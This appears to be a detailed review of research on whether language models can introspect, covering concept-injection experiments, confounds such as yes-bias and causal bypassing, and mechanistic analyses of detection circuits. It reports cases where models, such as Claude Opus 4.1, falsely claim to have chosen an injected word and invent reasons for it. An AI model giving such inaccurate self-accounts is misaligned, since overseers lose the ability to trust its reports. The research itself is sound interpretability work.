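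The model could reach this verdict from the text of the conversation alone, since "bread" has nothing to do with paintings, or from activations before the answer, which contain information about what it was going to say. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey left the text unchanged and injected the "bread" vector at the tokens of the original sentence. Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended. In one reply, it said it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after a line about a crooked painting.

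He measured how often models disowned the planted word across 50 pairs of sentences and words, and used three controls:

- **A different concept:** he injected an unrelated concept at the same tokens, to check that the effect depended on a match with the planted word.
- **A later injection:** he injected the matching concept after the planted word, at the question about whether it was an accident. This didn't reduce the number of apologies, so the concept had to be present before the answer.
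- **Repeating the sentence:** he checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

When comparing models, he measured the effect against either no injection or injecting an unrelated concept, using whichever led to fewer apologies because that made the test stricter. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other models showed a smaller one.

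The experiment tests grounding well because the verdict changes with the earlier activations. It also tests internality well because the visible text is identical with and without the injection. It bears indirectly on the fourth criterion, since the model has to compare the earlier state with the word "bread" rather than just name the concept.

A self-report can depend on a real internal state and still be inaccurate or come with an invented reason. The model's claim that it chose the word is false, although it agrees with the planted activations. Its explanation about a short story resembles those that Nisbett and Wilson collected from people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" and then named the detergent Tide.

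The injection may also have changed something other than an intention. If it made the model associate the painting with bread, the model would find "bread" a sensible answer even if it worked out its verdict from scratch. The model's ability to repeat the sentence shows that the injection left the words intact, but not that it left their associations unchanged.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) followed this up in Llama-3.1-70B without adding a concept vector. The researchers used pairs of requests such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". The model answered one of them and then judged whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Before the model made this judgment, the researchers replaced the information that attention heads read from the user's request with the corresponding information from the other request.

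When the model had chosen the food itself, this swap could make it wrongly claim that its answer had been prefilled. The same happened in all eight subject areas for at least one timing of the swap. When the researchers had prefilled an answer about haggis, the swap made the model less likely to say so. In the five areas they tested, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. It fell to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it gives a verdict.

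The swapped information contains the request itself as well as what Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret as the model's stored intention. After the swap, the model may in effect be responding to "Describe haggis", in which case an answer about pizza would look wrong whatever the model had intended. Without a swap, the model still flagged haggis as prefilled, even though haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". It must therefore have used more than relevance to the request, though it could have worked out again which food it would have chosen rather than retrieving a stored intention.

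In the original experiment, the injection worked best in Opus 4.1 slightly more than halfway through the model. The layer two-thirds of the way through, which was best in the first two experiments, had no useful effect. Lindsey takes this as evidence that models use several mechanisms for different kinds of self-report. If so, success on one of these tests doesn't imply success on another.

### Holding a concept in mind

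The fourth experiment tests whether models can control their activations, and it involves no injection. Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then compared their activations while writing the sentence with the concept vector for that word.

He used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

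cosine similarity = (*a* · *v*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *v*)

Here *a* is the activation, *v* is the concept vector, and *a* · *v* is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For an activation of (3, 4) and a concept vector of (1, 0), the similarity is 3 ÷ (5 × 1) = 0.6. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

On average, every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to think about it, most models represented it above the baseline for unrelated words, much as people find it hard not to think of a polar bear. This is unsurprising because the word is in the prompt, and attention heads may carry it forward regardless of the instruction. The difference between the two instructions is more interesting because both prompts contain the word.

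Promises of reward or punishment for thinking about the word affected the model much as direct instructions did. As a control, Lindsey used sentences that mention the word positively or negatively without asking the model to do anything, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between the positive and negative sentences was much smaller or absent, so positive wording alone doesn't explain the effect.

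The difference between the instructions appeared mainly in the second half of the models. In Opus 4.1, the word's representation returned to baseline by the final layer. In the Claude 3 models it stayed above baseline, as if the word were still a candidate for output. Lindsey suggests that a more capable model may be so confident about the next token that its prediction overwhelms other representations. This would be a simpler explanation than Opus 4.1 deliberately keeping the thought silent.

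None of the four criteria applies directly to this experiment, because the model doesn't report on its state. Lindsey acknowledges that the ability may not require introspection and may come from the mechanism a model uses when asked to write about a topic.

### Limits that Lindsey acknowledges

Each experiment in the original study used only one or a few prompts, so the results may depend heavily on their wording. This limitation also applies to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which use closely related prompts.

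Models never encounter concept injection in training or ordinary use, so their success or failure on these tests may be weak evidence about their reports on naturally occurring states. The vectors may also have meanings other than their labels. Anthropic argues that the labels are at least approximately right because models correctly identify many different concepts. This is reasonable for the successful trials but doesn't help explain the failures.

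The comparison between models is also hard to interpret. The models differ in size, training data and post-training, and any of these differences could explain the high scores of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

Lindsey doesn't claim to know how the models produce correct reports. He thinks the simplest explanation is that they use several narrow mechanisms that developed for other purposes, perhaps including one that detects unusual activations. Causal bypassing might also account for some correct reports. He advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from the results, because theories of consciousness disagree about the importance of introspection and few address how transformers work.

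## Other explanations for a correct report of an injection

In Lindsey's main experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named about a fifth of the injected concepts at the best setting, and it never reported an injection when there was none. The argument from such reports to introspection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether the model reports an injection depends on whether there was one.
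2. The injection doesn't just push the model towards answering "yes".
3. The injection affects the report only through the internal state that the report describes.
4. The report picks out a change inside the model, and not just anything odd about the trial.
5. Therefore, the model has reported on its own internal state.

Critics mostly accept the first premise. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports no false positives across a range of prompts, and Lederman and Mahowald found none in 30 control trials with Qwen3-235B or in 50 with Llama 3.1 405B. Thirty trials are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of several per cent, but the detection rates at the best layers are far higher.

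### Privileged access

The input text is identical on injection and control trials, so any difference in the model's reports must come from inside the model. This gives concept injection an advantage over most other tests of self-knowledge. A model has privileged access if it uses information about its own state that nobody could recover from the input text.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defends this requirement against a "lightweight" definition by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan. Under their definition, a model introspects whenever it describes an internal state accurately and a causal process links that state to the description. In their example, a model seemed to correctly infer its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is picked, from its own output. Anyone else reading that output could have made the same inference.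 The stricter definition requires the model to be more reliable about itself than an outsider could be with the same amount of computation or less.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel show how easily an experiment can fail this requirement. They re-examined a study in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a chosen direction. The model saw some sentences with their group labels and then had to label new ones. It did better than chance, which suggested that it could read its own activations. Singh's team then trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the vectors that enter the first layer, which encode the words but nothing that the layers compute from them. For groups based on the main directions of variation in the activations, the classifier matched or beat the model. In another version, the direction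 tracked whether a sentence described wrongdoing. When the team replaced it with an arbitrary direction, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label.

The model could therefore have done the original task by noticing what the sentences had in common. Concept injection rules this out because the injected vector doesn't change the prompt. The model could still notice the concept in its own reply, but Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen's first token, produced before it had any reply to read, often settled whether it was claiming a detection.

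### A push towards "yes"

If any large change to the activations makes a model more likely to say "yes", the model could correctly answer "no" on control trials and "yes" on injection trials without any introspection.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this kind of yes-bias in Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a sentence such as "The door opens slowly" and asked whether it had detected one. They measured the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO", which was −3.96 without an injection. They then repeated the injections with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

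Injection shifted the logit difference by almost the same amount on both kinds of question. With the strongest injection at the earliest layer, the difference rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the unrelated ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The team had calculated a detection accuracy of up to 97.3% after correcting for the model's usual preference for "NO", but the results on the unrelated questions show that the general shift explains all of that accuracy.

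This is strong evidence about Llama-3.1-8B and weaker evidence about Claude. The injection raised Llama's logit difference by 3.19, from −3.96 to −0.77, so the model would still usually have answered "NO". Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, said that it detected a thought and often named the right one.

Injection produced no extra "yes" answers to Lindsey's unrelated questions but, as with steering, counting answers can miss a shift in the logits. For example, an injection could add 3.2 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question without changing the answers to the unrelated ones.

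| Question | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −3.96 | −0.76 | 1.9% | 32% |
| Can humans breathe underwater? | −9 | −5.8 | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Lindsey's control therefore can't rule out a moderate push. A better test would compare the logit shifts, or use unrelated questions on which the model is about as unsure as it is on the detection question.

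Injection could also make a model less confident in every answer, which would move a firm "no" towards "yes" and a firm "yes" towards "no". Researchers can test for this by asking the reverse question, "Was this a control trial?", and an unrelated question whose answer is yes, such as whether the Earth is round. Both answers should move towards "no" if injection only lowers confidence, but the answer to the reversed question should move further if the model detects the injection.

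Lederman and Mahowald's results count against a general bias towards answering "yes" in the two larger models. They studied trials where the model denied an injection, using the logit lens, which computes token probabilities from the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials, before later layers reduced it. On unrelated questions, injection substantially lowered this ratio, whereas a general bias towards "yes" would have raised it.

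A model may still be biased towards "yes" on questions that resemble the detection question. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald kept most of the experiment's wording but asked whether another model had received an injection, whether Qwen felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so detections at those layers may reflect only this bias.

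At other layers, Qwen said "yes" more often about itself than in any of these controls, but it still made many false claims in the controls. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, it reported the feeling of having hands in 29% of coherent replies and agreed about the cow in 16.3%. Some of its correct detections at that setting are therefore probably due to the bias, and the gap between the detection rate and these control rates measures introspection better than the detection rate alone. Lederman and Mahowald chose the settings for their later tests partly because Qwen rarely said "yes" about the other model at those settings, so the questions about hands and the cow are the fairer comparison.

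### Which of ten sentences?

A bias toward answering yes can't explain correct answers to a question that isn't yes-or-no. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept at the tokens of one, and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. They repeated the trial with the injection in each of the ten positions, so a preference for a particular number or sentence would not have raised the score.

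Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The model reached 88% with injections at layer 2 and 76% at layer 3, but did no better than guessing with injections at about layer 11 or later. In a second test, the team injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. At layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, compared with 50% for guessing.

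These results show that information about the injection's place and size can reach the answer, even in a model whose yes-or-no answers were worthless. They are weaker evidence that the model registers a change in its internal state. In a version with five sentences, the team injected at layer 2 and measured attention from the end of the prompt. On every trial, all 32 heads in the next layer increased their attention to the injected sentence more than to any other. The model may therefore give that sentence's number only because the sentence stands out. A useful control would repeat the injection but ask which sentence is the most cheerful. If the model still chose the injected sentence, the original test would be measuring what attracts the model's attention.

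Adding an "origami" vector in the earliest layers may be much like changing the text, because the residual stream at a word is still mostly a code for that word. This is less likely about two-thirds of the way through the model, where Lindsey found that detecting and naming concepts worked best.

### Causal bypassing

An injection can lead to an accurate report without the model detecting the state it reports. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, illustrate this with two causal diagrams. In the first, the intervention causes the internal state, which causes the report. In the second, the intervention causes the state and the report separately. The report is accurate in both cases, but it depends on the state only in the first.

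In one of their examples, researchers train a model to take risks and then ask about its attitude to risk. The training may both make the model take risks and teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". The model would then still repeat this fact if it stopped taking risks.

Similarly, naming an injected concept is weak evidence of introspection because the vector makes the concept's name more likely even without introspection. Morris and Plunkett originally considered detecting an injection much stronger evidence. A vector that represents text in capital letters has nothing to do with being injected, so they saw no way for it to make the model say "I detect an injected thought" except through the model's altered state. They thought Lindsey's experiment was the only one that effectively ruled out causal bypassing.

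A commenter then suggested another route, in which an injection might incline a model to bring up bread, and claiming to detect a thought would be a natural way to do so. Similarly, a playwright who has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into his play about Wilder Penfield might write a scene in which Penfield stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The patient says yes, he sees an aardvark, but the playwright included the "yes" only to make room for the aardvark. Morris and Plunkett edited their post to say that even the detection question might not avoid causal bypassing.

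Lindsey responded to this objection by running the control with the changed prompt, which let the model mention bread without claiming a detection. The detection rate stayed about the same. The commenter called this decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but still thought a subtler form of bypassing was possible. Another participant proposed a stricter test, in which the researcher tells the model that any injected thoughts will be about trumpets and then injects the concept of bread. An inclination to mention bread would then be a poor reason to say "yes".

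Qwen's wrong guesses in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments are also evidence against the playwright explanation. If Qwen said "yes" to make room for "bread", it should then have mentioned bread. But when it named a wrong concept, it usually said "apple".

Another way to limit bypassing is to stop injecting before the model answers. In the blog post *Small models can introspect, too* (2025), Theia Vogel steered a Qwen model while it processed a first message and a prepared reply, then removed the vector and asked about the injection in a second message. The vector could then affect the answer only through what the model had stored while processing the earlier text, which later tokens read through attention. *Latent Introspection* reports a similar experiment, in which the model could detect injections into its earlier context although it usually denied them. When the prompt also contained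 accurate information about how a model might introspect, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false positives.

In Qwen, Lederman and Mahowald stopped some injections at the end of the prompt and continued others through the reply. The detection rate was similar either way, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection stopped early, at least for injections in the second half of its layers. So detection doesn't depend on the vector still being active during the reply, though naming the concept often does. This rules out only the simplest form of bypassing, because the stored information still contains traces of the concept. Lederman and Mahowald also point out that an injection can have lasting effects that the model never recognises.

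### An internal change or any oddity

Even if the injection affects the report through the model's internal state, the model may detect only that the trial is unusual. In Lindsey's main experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "something is odd here" are true on the same trials, so a correct report can't show which one the model is responding to.

To test whether models detect injections specifically, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to push a concept. The prompt began with about twenty lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept. A model that detects injections specifically shouldn't report one in this condition. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

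In the two-way version, the model could choose only between reporting an injected thought and reporting none. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of very few false positives and a substantial detection rate, but they also reported injections on gaslight trials. The table gives the rates for the other three models.

| Model | Reported an injection: control | Injection | Gaslight prompt |
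|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when prompted to obsess over a concept as when a concept was actually injected.

This result is less damaging than it looks. When a model reads "You can't stop thinking about apples" and must then say whether a researcher has put a thought into its mind, the text gives it a good reason to say yes. The text on injection trials gives no such reason, so the model could reach the same answer in two different ways, especially when "prompt manipulation" isn't one of the options.

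The three-way version adds that option. With the main prompt, Llama-3.1-70B did little better than chance and chose "thought injection" too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma also failed. The results below come from Llama-3.1-70B with a second, more conversational prompt.

| What researchers did | Model said "control" | Model said "injection" | Model said "prompt manipulation" |
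|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used the gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh's team counts this as a failure because the model called real injections "injection" and "prompt manipulation" about equally often. The model was inaccurate, but its answers varied with what the researchers did. When it said that something had happened, it answered "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection, 38% after a gaslight prompt and 34% when nothing had happened. The model may therefore have some information about the source. The evidence is slight, because the rates varied widely between concepts and the team reports results from the layer and strength at which each model was most accurate.

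The best setting for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. An injection that early may resemble a change to the text, which would make it unusually hard to tell from a manipulated prompt. Gemma-3-27B's best two-way setting was layer 8, and it detected far fewer injections in this experiment than in the one by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who injected at layer 37. Repeating the three-way test with successful injections in later layers would show whether depth matters. Singh's team couldn't run the three-way test on the Claude models because their weights aren't public.

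Another, more basic reply is that detecting an oddity caused from inside is already a form of access. A passenger who feels sick may not know whether the food or the boat is the cause, but he has still noticed something about his own condition. Singh and colleagues agree that the experiment satisfies the requirement of privileged access, and that a genuine monitor of internal states might not know where those states came from. They object to the stronger claim that the model tracks interventions on its activations. A rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector is unusually long would also detect many injections, and whether such a detector represents the model's own state is a separate question. They conclude that success on the two-way test isn't sufficient evidence of introspection, but they don't conclude that models can't introspect.

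### Detection without identification

If models detect only that something is unusual, they should often detect an injection without identifying the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found this in both models they tested. Qwen reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

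Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word. When simply asked to name a word, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama hardly ever says "apple" when asked the same thing, so this doesn't explain its guesses. In both models, the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, and in Qwen this remained true when Lederman and Mahowald excluded every "apple".

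Other results also suggest that detection and identification work differently. Identification, unlike detection, often depended on continuing the injection through the reply. In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald prefilled the model's opening reply with the concept itself, for example "Bread." instead of "Ok." This improved identification more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gain was 17.7 percentage points for identification and 11.4 for detection. There were still no false positives, so the odd word alone wasn't enough to make the models report an injection.

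Third, Qwen took longer to reach a correct answer than a wrong one. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. A natural reading is that the model first detects something and then makes a default guess, unless the continuing injection has time to push it towards the right word.

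The judge had instructions to be extremely lenient about correctness, and this weakens the evidence that wrong guesses are unrelated to the injected concept. If Qwen said "cake" when the concept was bread, the judge may have counted this as correct, which would leave mostly unrelated words among the wrong guesses. Leniency can't explain why "apple" was so common, but it could hide a mechanism that is partly sensitive to content.

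Lederman and Mahowald still call the ability introspection. They compare it with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people correctly detect that something has happened and then invent an explanation. If they are right, the third premise holds only for a modest report, such as "something is unusual", and the specific report of a thought about bread goes beyond what the model has detected.

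How often researchers find the ability also depends on what they count. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* used a strict criterion for sampled replies and reports a null result on one of the two models that Lederman and Mahowald tested. They counted detections even when the model didn't correctly identify the concept, and calculated their rates from coherent replies only. The null result suggests that something about Claude, such as the assistant character that Anthropic trained, makes introspection possible, but it doesn't test this explanation.

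### Injected concepts taken for things seen

Models that process images allow another test of whether a report identifies an internal change, because the model can attribute a concept either to an injection or to the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that models sometimes attributed injected concepts to the picture and pictured concepts to an injection.

With the standard prompt, Gemma-3-27B gave almost no false positives (reports of an injected thought when there was none). With a paraphrased prompt, it gave them for 93% of pictures of everyday things, and named ideas associated with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. InternVL3.5-8B made the same kind of error for 150 of 151 pictures, even with the standard prompt. Low false-positive rates therefore depend on the model, the wording of the prompt and the control material.

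Gemma also made the opposite error, listing the injected concept as a visible object, and did so more often as injections grew stronger. With a plain grey image, it made this error in none of the trials at the lowest strength and in 51% at four times that strength. The team also injected visual concept vectors at the image tokens of real photographs and asked for captions, without mentioning thoughts. Gemma included the injected object, which was not in the photograph, in 87% of the captions.

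Gemma flagged different kinds of vectors as injections depending on where they were injected. At the image's tokens, it almost never flagged concept vectors, which it reported as things it saw, but it flagged strong random vectors in up to 46% of trials. This fits the anomaly explanation, because a concept such as pizza makes sense as part of a picture and random noise doesn't. The pattern reversed when the vectors were injected while Gemma was writing its answer. It then flagged 44.7% of concept vectors and no random vectors of the same relative strength. Gemma therefore doesn't report every disturbance of a given size, and a general anomaly detector would have to respond to different things in the two places.

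A model may have information about an injection without reporting it. When the question about an injection came before the question about the image, Gemma reported no injections. The team then added a vector that separated trials on which the model leaned towards "yes" from those on which it leaned towards "no". With this vector, Gemma named the right concept as an injected thought in 38.7% of trials, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. The team used the same vector for every concept, so it couldn't have supplied the right name. But with the standard prompt, the vector mainly produced false alarms.

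### What each explanation predicts

Every explanation predicts no reports on control trials and some reports on injection trials, so the report rates in those two conditions can't distinguish the explanations. The concept the model names after an injection can help, as can its answers in the other two conditions, prompt manipulation and unrelated questions. In prompt manipulation, researchers use the text to push a concept without altering the activations. In the unrelated-questions condition, they ask questions whose correct answer is "no" during an injection.

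| Explanation | Control | Injection | Prompt manipulation | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias | No report | Report | No report, unless the text itself favours "yes" | Same shift towards "yes" |
| Causal bypassing through an inclination to mention the concept | No report | Report, followed by the injected concept | Report, followed by the concept in the prompt | Little shift, unless "yes" helps to introduce the concept |
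| Anomaly detection | No report | Report, often with the wrong concept | Report | No shift |
| Detection of internal changes specifically | No report | Report, with or without the right concept | No report of an injection | No shift |
| Results so far | Few or no reports in most models that reproduce Lindsey's result | Reports on some trials, often with the wrong concept in Qwen3-235B | Frequent reports in Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B | Same shift in Llama-3.1-8B; no extra "yes" answers in Claude Opus 4.1 |

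## How models produce the report and whether it represents their own state

Researchers have begun to study how a model produces a report of an injection by ablating and patching the components involved, as they would for any other behaviour.

### The default "no" in Gemma-3-27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, applies these methods mainly to Gemma-3-27B. The team used Lindsey's prompt and injected each of 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, running 100 trials per concept. The model detected 38.2% of the injections, but the rate varied widely by concept. It detected 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials and 63 in none. For example, it detected "garlic" in every trial and never detected "silk".

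There were no false positives, but only because the prompts numbered the trials from 1 to 10. Some other numbers made the model report thoughts that nobody had injected. For example, "Trial 30" reliably led it to report apples.

The researchers measured identification separately by prefilling the reply with a claim to have detected a thought and letting the model finish the sentence. The model detected injections best when they were made in the middle layers, but it named the concept more easily the later the layer. The second result is unsurprising, since an injection in a late layer can supply the word almost directly.

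They then ablated one component at a time after the injection, replacing its output with its average over runs without an injection. Ablating the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when copied from an injected run into an uninjected one. Replacing the output of a whole attention layer made little difference, but attention in other layers may have compensated for the loss.

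The team studied the MLPs using transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, with only a few of the transcoder's many features active at a time. The researchers ranked these features by how strongly they pushed the answer towards "no" and called the top 200 "gates". In ordinary text, the highest-ranked gate is active around an emphatic no, as in "a resounding NO". During the detection question, gates tend to be most active when there is no injection and to become less active as an injection grows stronger.

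When the researchers set the gates on injection trials back to their uninjected values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into uninjected ones, the model claimed to detect an injection in up to 25.1% of them. An injection therefore seems to work largely by suppressing the model's default answer of "no". The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" had no measurable effect.

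This is weaker evidence against a simple push towards "yes" than it may seem, because subtracting 3 from the logit for "no" changes the odds of "yes" against "no" exactly as much as adding 3 to the logit for "yes". The important question is whether an injection also suppresses "no" on unrelated questions.

The gates receive their signal from earlier features called evidence carriers. Each carrier becomes more active as an injection in its preferred direction grows stronger. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to interjections and changes of topic. Setting the carriers back to their uninjected values roughly doubled the activity of the main gate, which confirms that they normally suppress it.

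The invented numbers below illustrate how two simple carriers can produce a gate that responds to both positive and negative changes along a direction. One carrier responds to positive amounts of that direction and the other to negative amounts. The gate's activity is 10 minus three times the sum of the carriers' activities, with a minimum of zero.

| Amount added | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Gate |
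|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Gemma has hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them is essential. The team had to reset 441,000 to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Copying all their values into uninjected runs raised detection only to about 10.5%, so the explanation of how carriers lead to a report is still incomplete.

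### Why one "yes" direction isn't enough

The concepts the model detects might be those whose vectors happen to point along a single direction that makes it say "yes". To test this, the team split the 500 concepts into those the model detected on at least 32% of trials and those it detected less often, then subtracted the second group's average vector from the first group's. They could then divide any concept vector into a component along the resulting direction and a remainder.

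For example, a detected concept might be the vector (4, 1) and an undetected one (1, 2), where the first number is the amount along the direction. Swapping the first numbers would turn the detected concept into (1, 1), and swapping the second numbers instead would turn it into (4, 2). If only the direction mattered, the first swap should stop the model from detecting the concept, and the second should not affect detection.

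| Concepts | Original vector | Amount along the direction swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts matter about equally. The direction seems to distinguish concrete, factual material from vague or uncertain material, and it is almost perpendicular to the direction associated with refusing requests.

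The researchers also used opposite vectors to test whether a single linear effect could explain detection. If adding a vector raises the log-odds of "yes" by 3, and the effect is linear, adding its negative should lower them by 3. For each pair of concepts, A and B, they injected A − B and B − A separately. The model reported an injection both times for 23.3% of pairs of detected concepts and 3.2% of pairs of undetected concepts. A single linear effect can't produce this result, but carriers that respond to opposite changes and suppress the same gate can.

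### How training creates the ability

The base version of Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so its reports did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. To find out which stage of post-training changes this, the team tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers have released a copy from each stage.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. The next is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let *p* be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and *p*₀ the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage gives it. For each pair, DPO calculates

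margin = [log *p*(preferred) − log *p*₀(preferred)] − [log *p*(rejected) − log *p*₀(rejected)]

loss = −log *σ*(*β* × margin)

where *σ*(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*z*) and *β* controls how much the margin counts. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. If the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen by 1 and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 2, the margin is 3. With *β* = 0.1, the loss has then dropped from 0.693 to 0.554. The model learns from the contrast between two answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning shows it only what to imitate.

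OLMo still gave many false positives after supervised fine-tuning. DPO was the first stage after which it gave almost none but still made some correct detections. The researchers also did their own training on the fine-tuned model, using 5,000 preference pairs in different ways.

| Version of OLMo | Detection rate minus false-positive rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Released after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
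| Released after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |

The negative differences mean that the model claimed fewer detections with an injection than without one. Garbled replies may be part of the reason, because the judge counted them as failures to detect.

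The content of the pairs mattered little. They covered areas such as code, mathematics and safety, and leaving out any one area still gave a difference of at least 8.3 points. Training on multilingual pairs alone gave a difference of 14.9 points. The ability therefore doesn't seem to come from examples about introspection.

Contrastive training may instead give the model a firm default "no" that an injection can interrupt. This would fit the results for Gemma's base model, where the main gate responds much more weakly to injections and no layer, including layer 45, stands out when ablated. But the team didn't find out how preference training builds the gates. Its own DPO run on the base model produced a difference of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the released model, so something else in Gemma's post-training must contribute.

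Post-training can also hide the ability, since training models to refuse some requests may teach them to deny having thoughts. Weakening Gemma's learned refusals raised detection at injection strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The difference between the two rates grew from 10.8 to 56.5 points, so the change did more than make the model say "yes" to everything. The main gate still responded to injections as usual, which suggests that the default "no" and the learned refusals are separate obstacles to a report.

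### Gate heads and router heads

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that needs neither transcoders nor a judge. The prompt lists ten words with labels such as 0 to 9. The researchers inject a concept vector at one of the words or inject nothing, and the model has to answer with a label or "none". They read the answer from the logits at the first output token, so the model can't infer an injection from text it has already written. Hahami's team had also asked which of ten places contained an injection, but the "none" option lets researchers study separately whether the model reports an injection and where it locates it.

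The table gives averages over six versions of the task. The labels were digits, letters or number words, either in order or shuffled. Guessing at random among the ten positions would give 10% on injected runs.

| Model | Correct position on injected runs | Correct "none" on clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Some failures don't show in the averages. With shuffled digits, Llama answered "none" on only 13.3% of clean runs. The results in the first column are also for favourable concepts, because the team had searched the vocabulary for the 300 that the models located best and then tested 100 of them on new word lists.

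The researchers used activation patching to search the middle layers for a set of 32 heads that together affect whether the model reports any position, and called them gate heads. (They are unrelated to the gate features in Gemma-3-27B, which are parts of MLPs.) When the researchers replaced the outputs of a set of these heads in injected runs with those from clean runs, "none" answers rose from 37.7% to 81.5% in Qwen, from 25.3% to 60.7% in Llama and from 23.8% to 80.7% in Gemma. Copying gate-head outputs from injected runs into clean ones had the opposite effect, raising position reports in Gemma from 12.2% to 62.6%.

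One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, affect which position the model names. After an injection, they attend more to the token just after the injected word. When the team redirected this attention to the token after a different word, Qwen named the new position in 63.2% of runs and Llama in 70.0%. Gemma named the new position in 36.0% of runs and still named the true one in 27.6%.

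The crossed test combined the two interventions. In a clean run, the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, such as 2, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another, such as 7.

| Model | Named the gate heads' position | Named the router heads' position | Named each other position, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
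| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | 2.0% |

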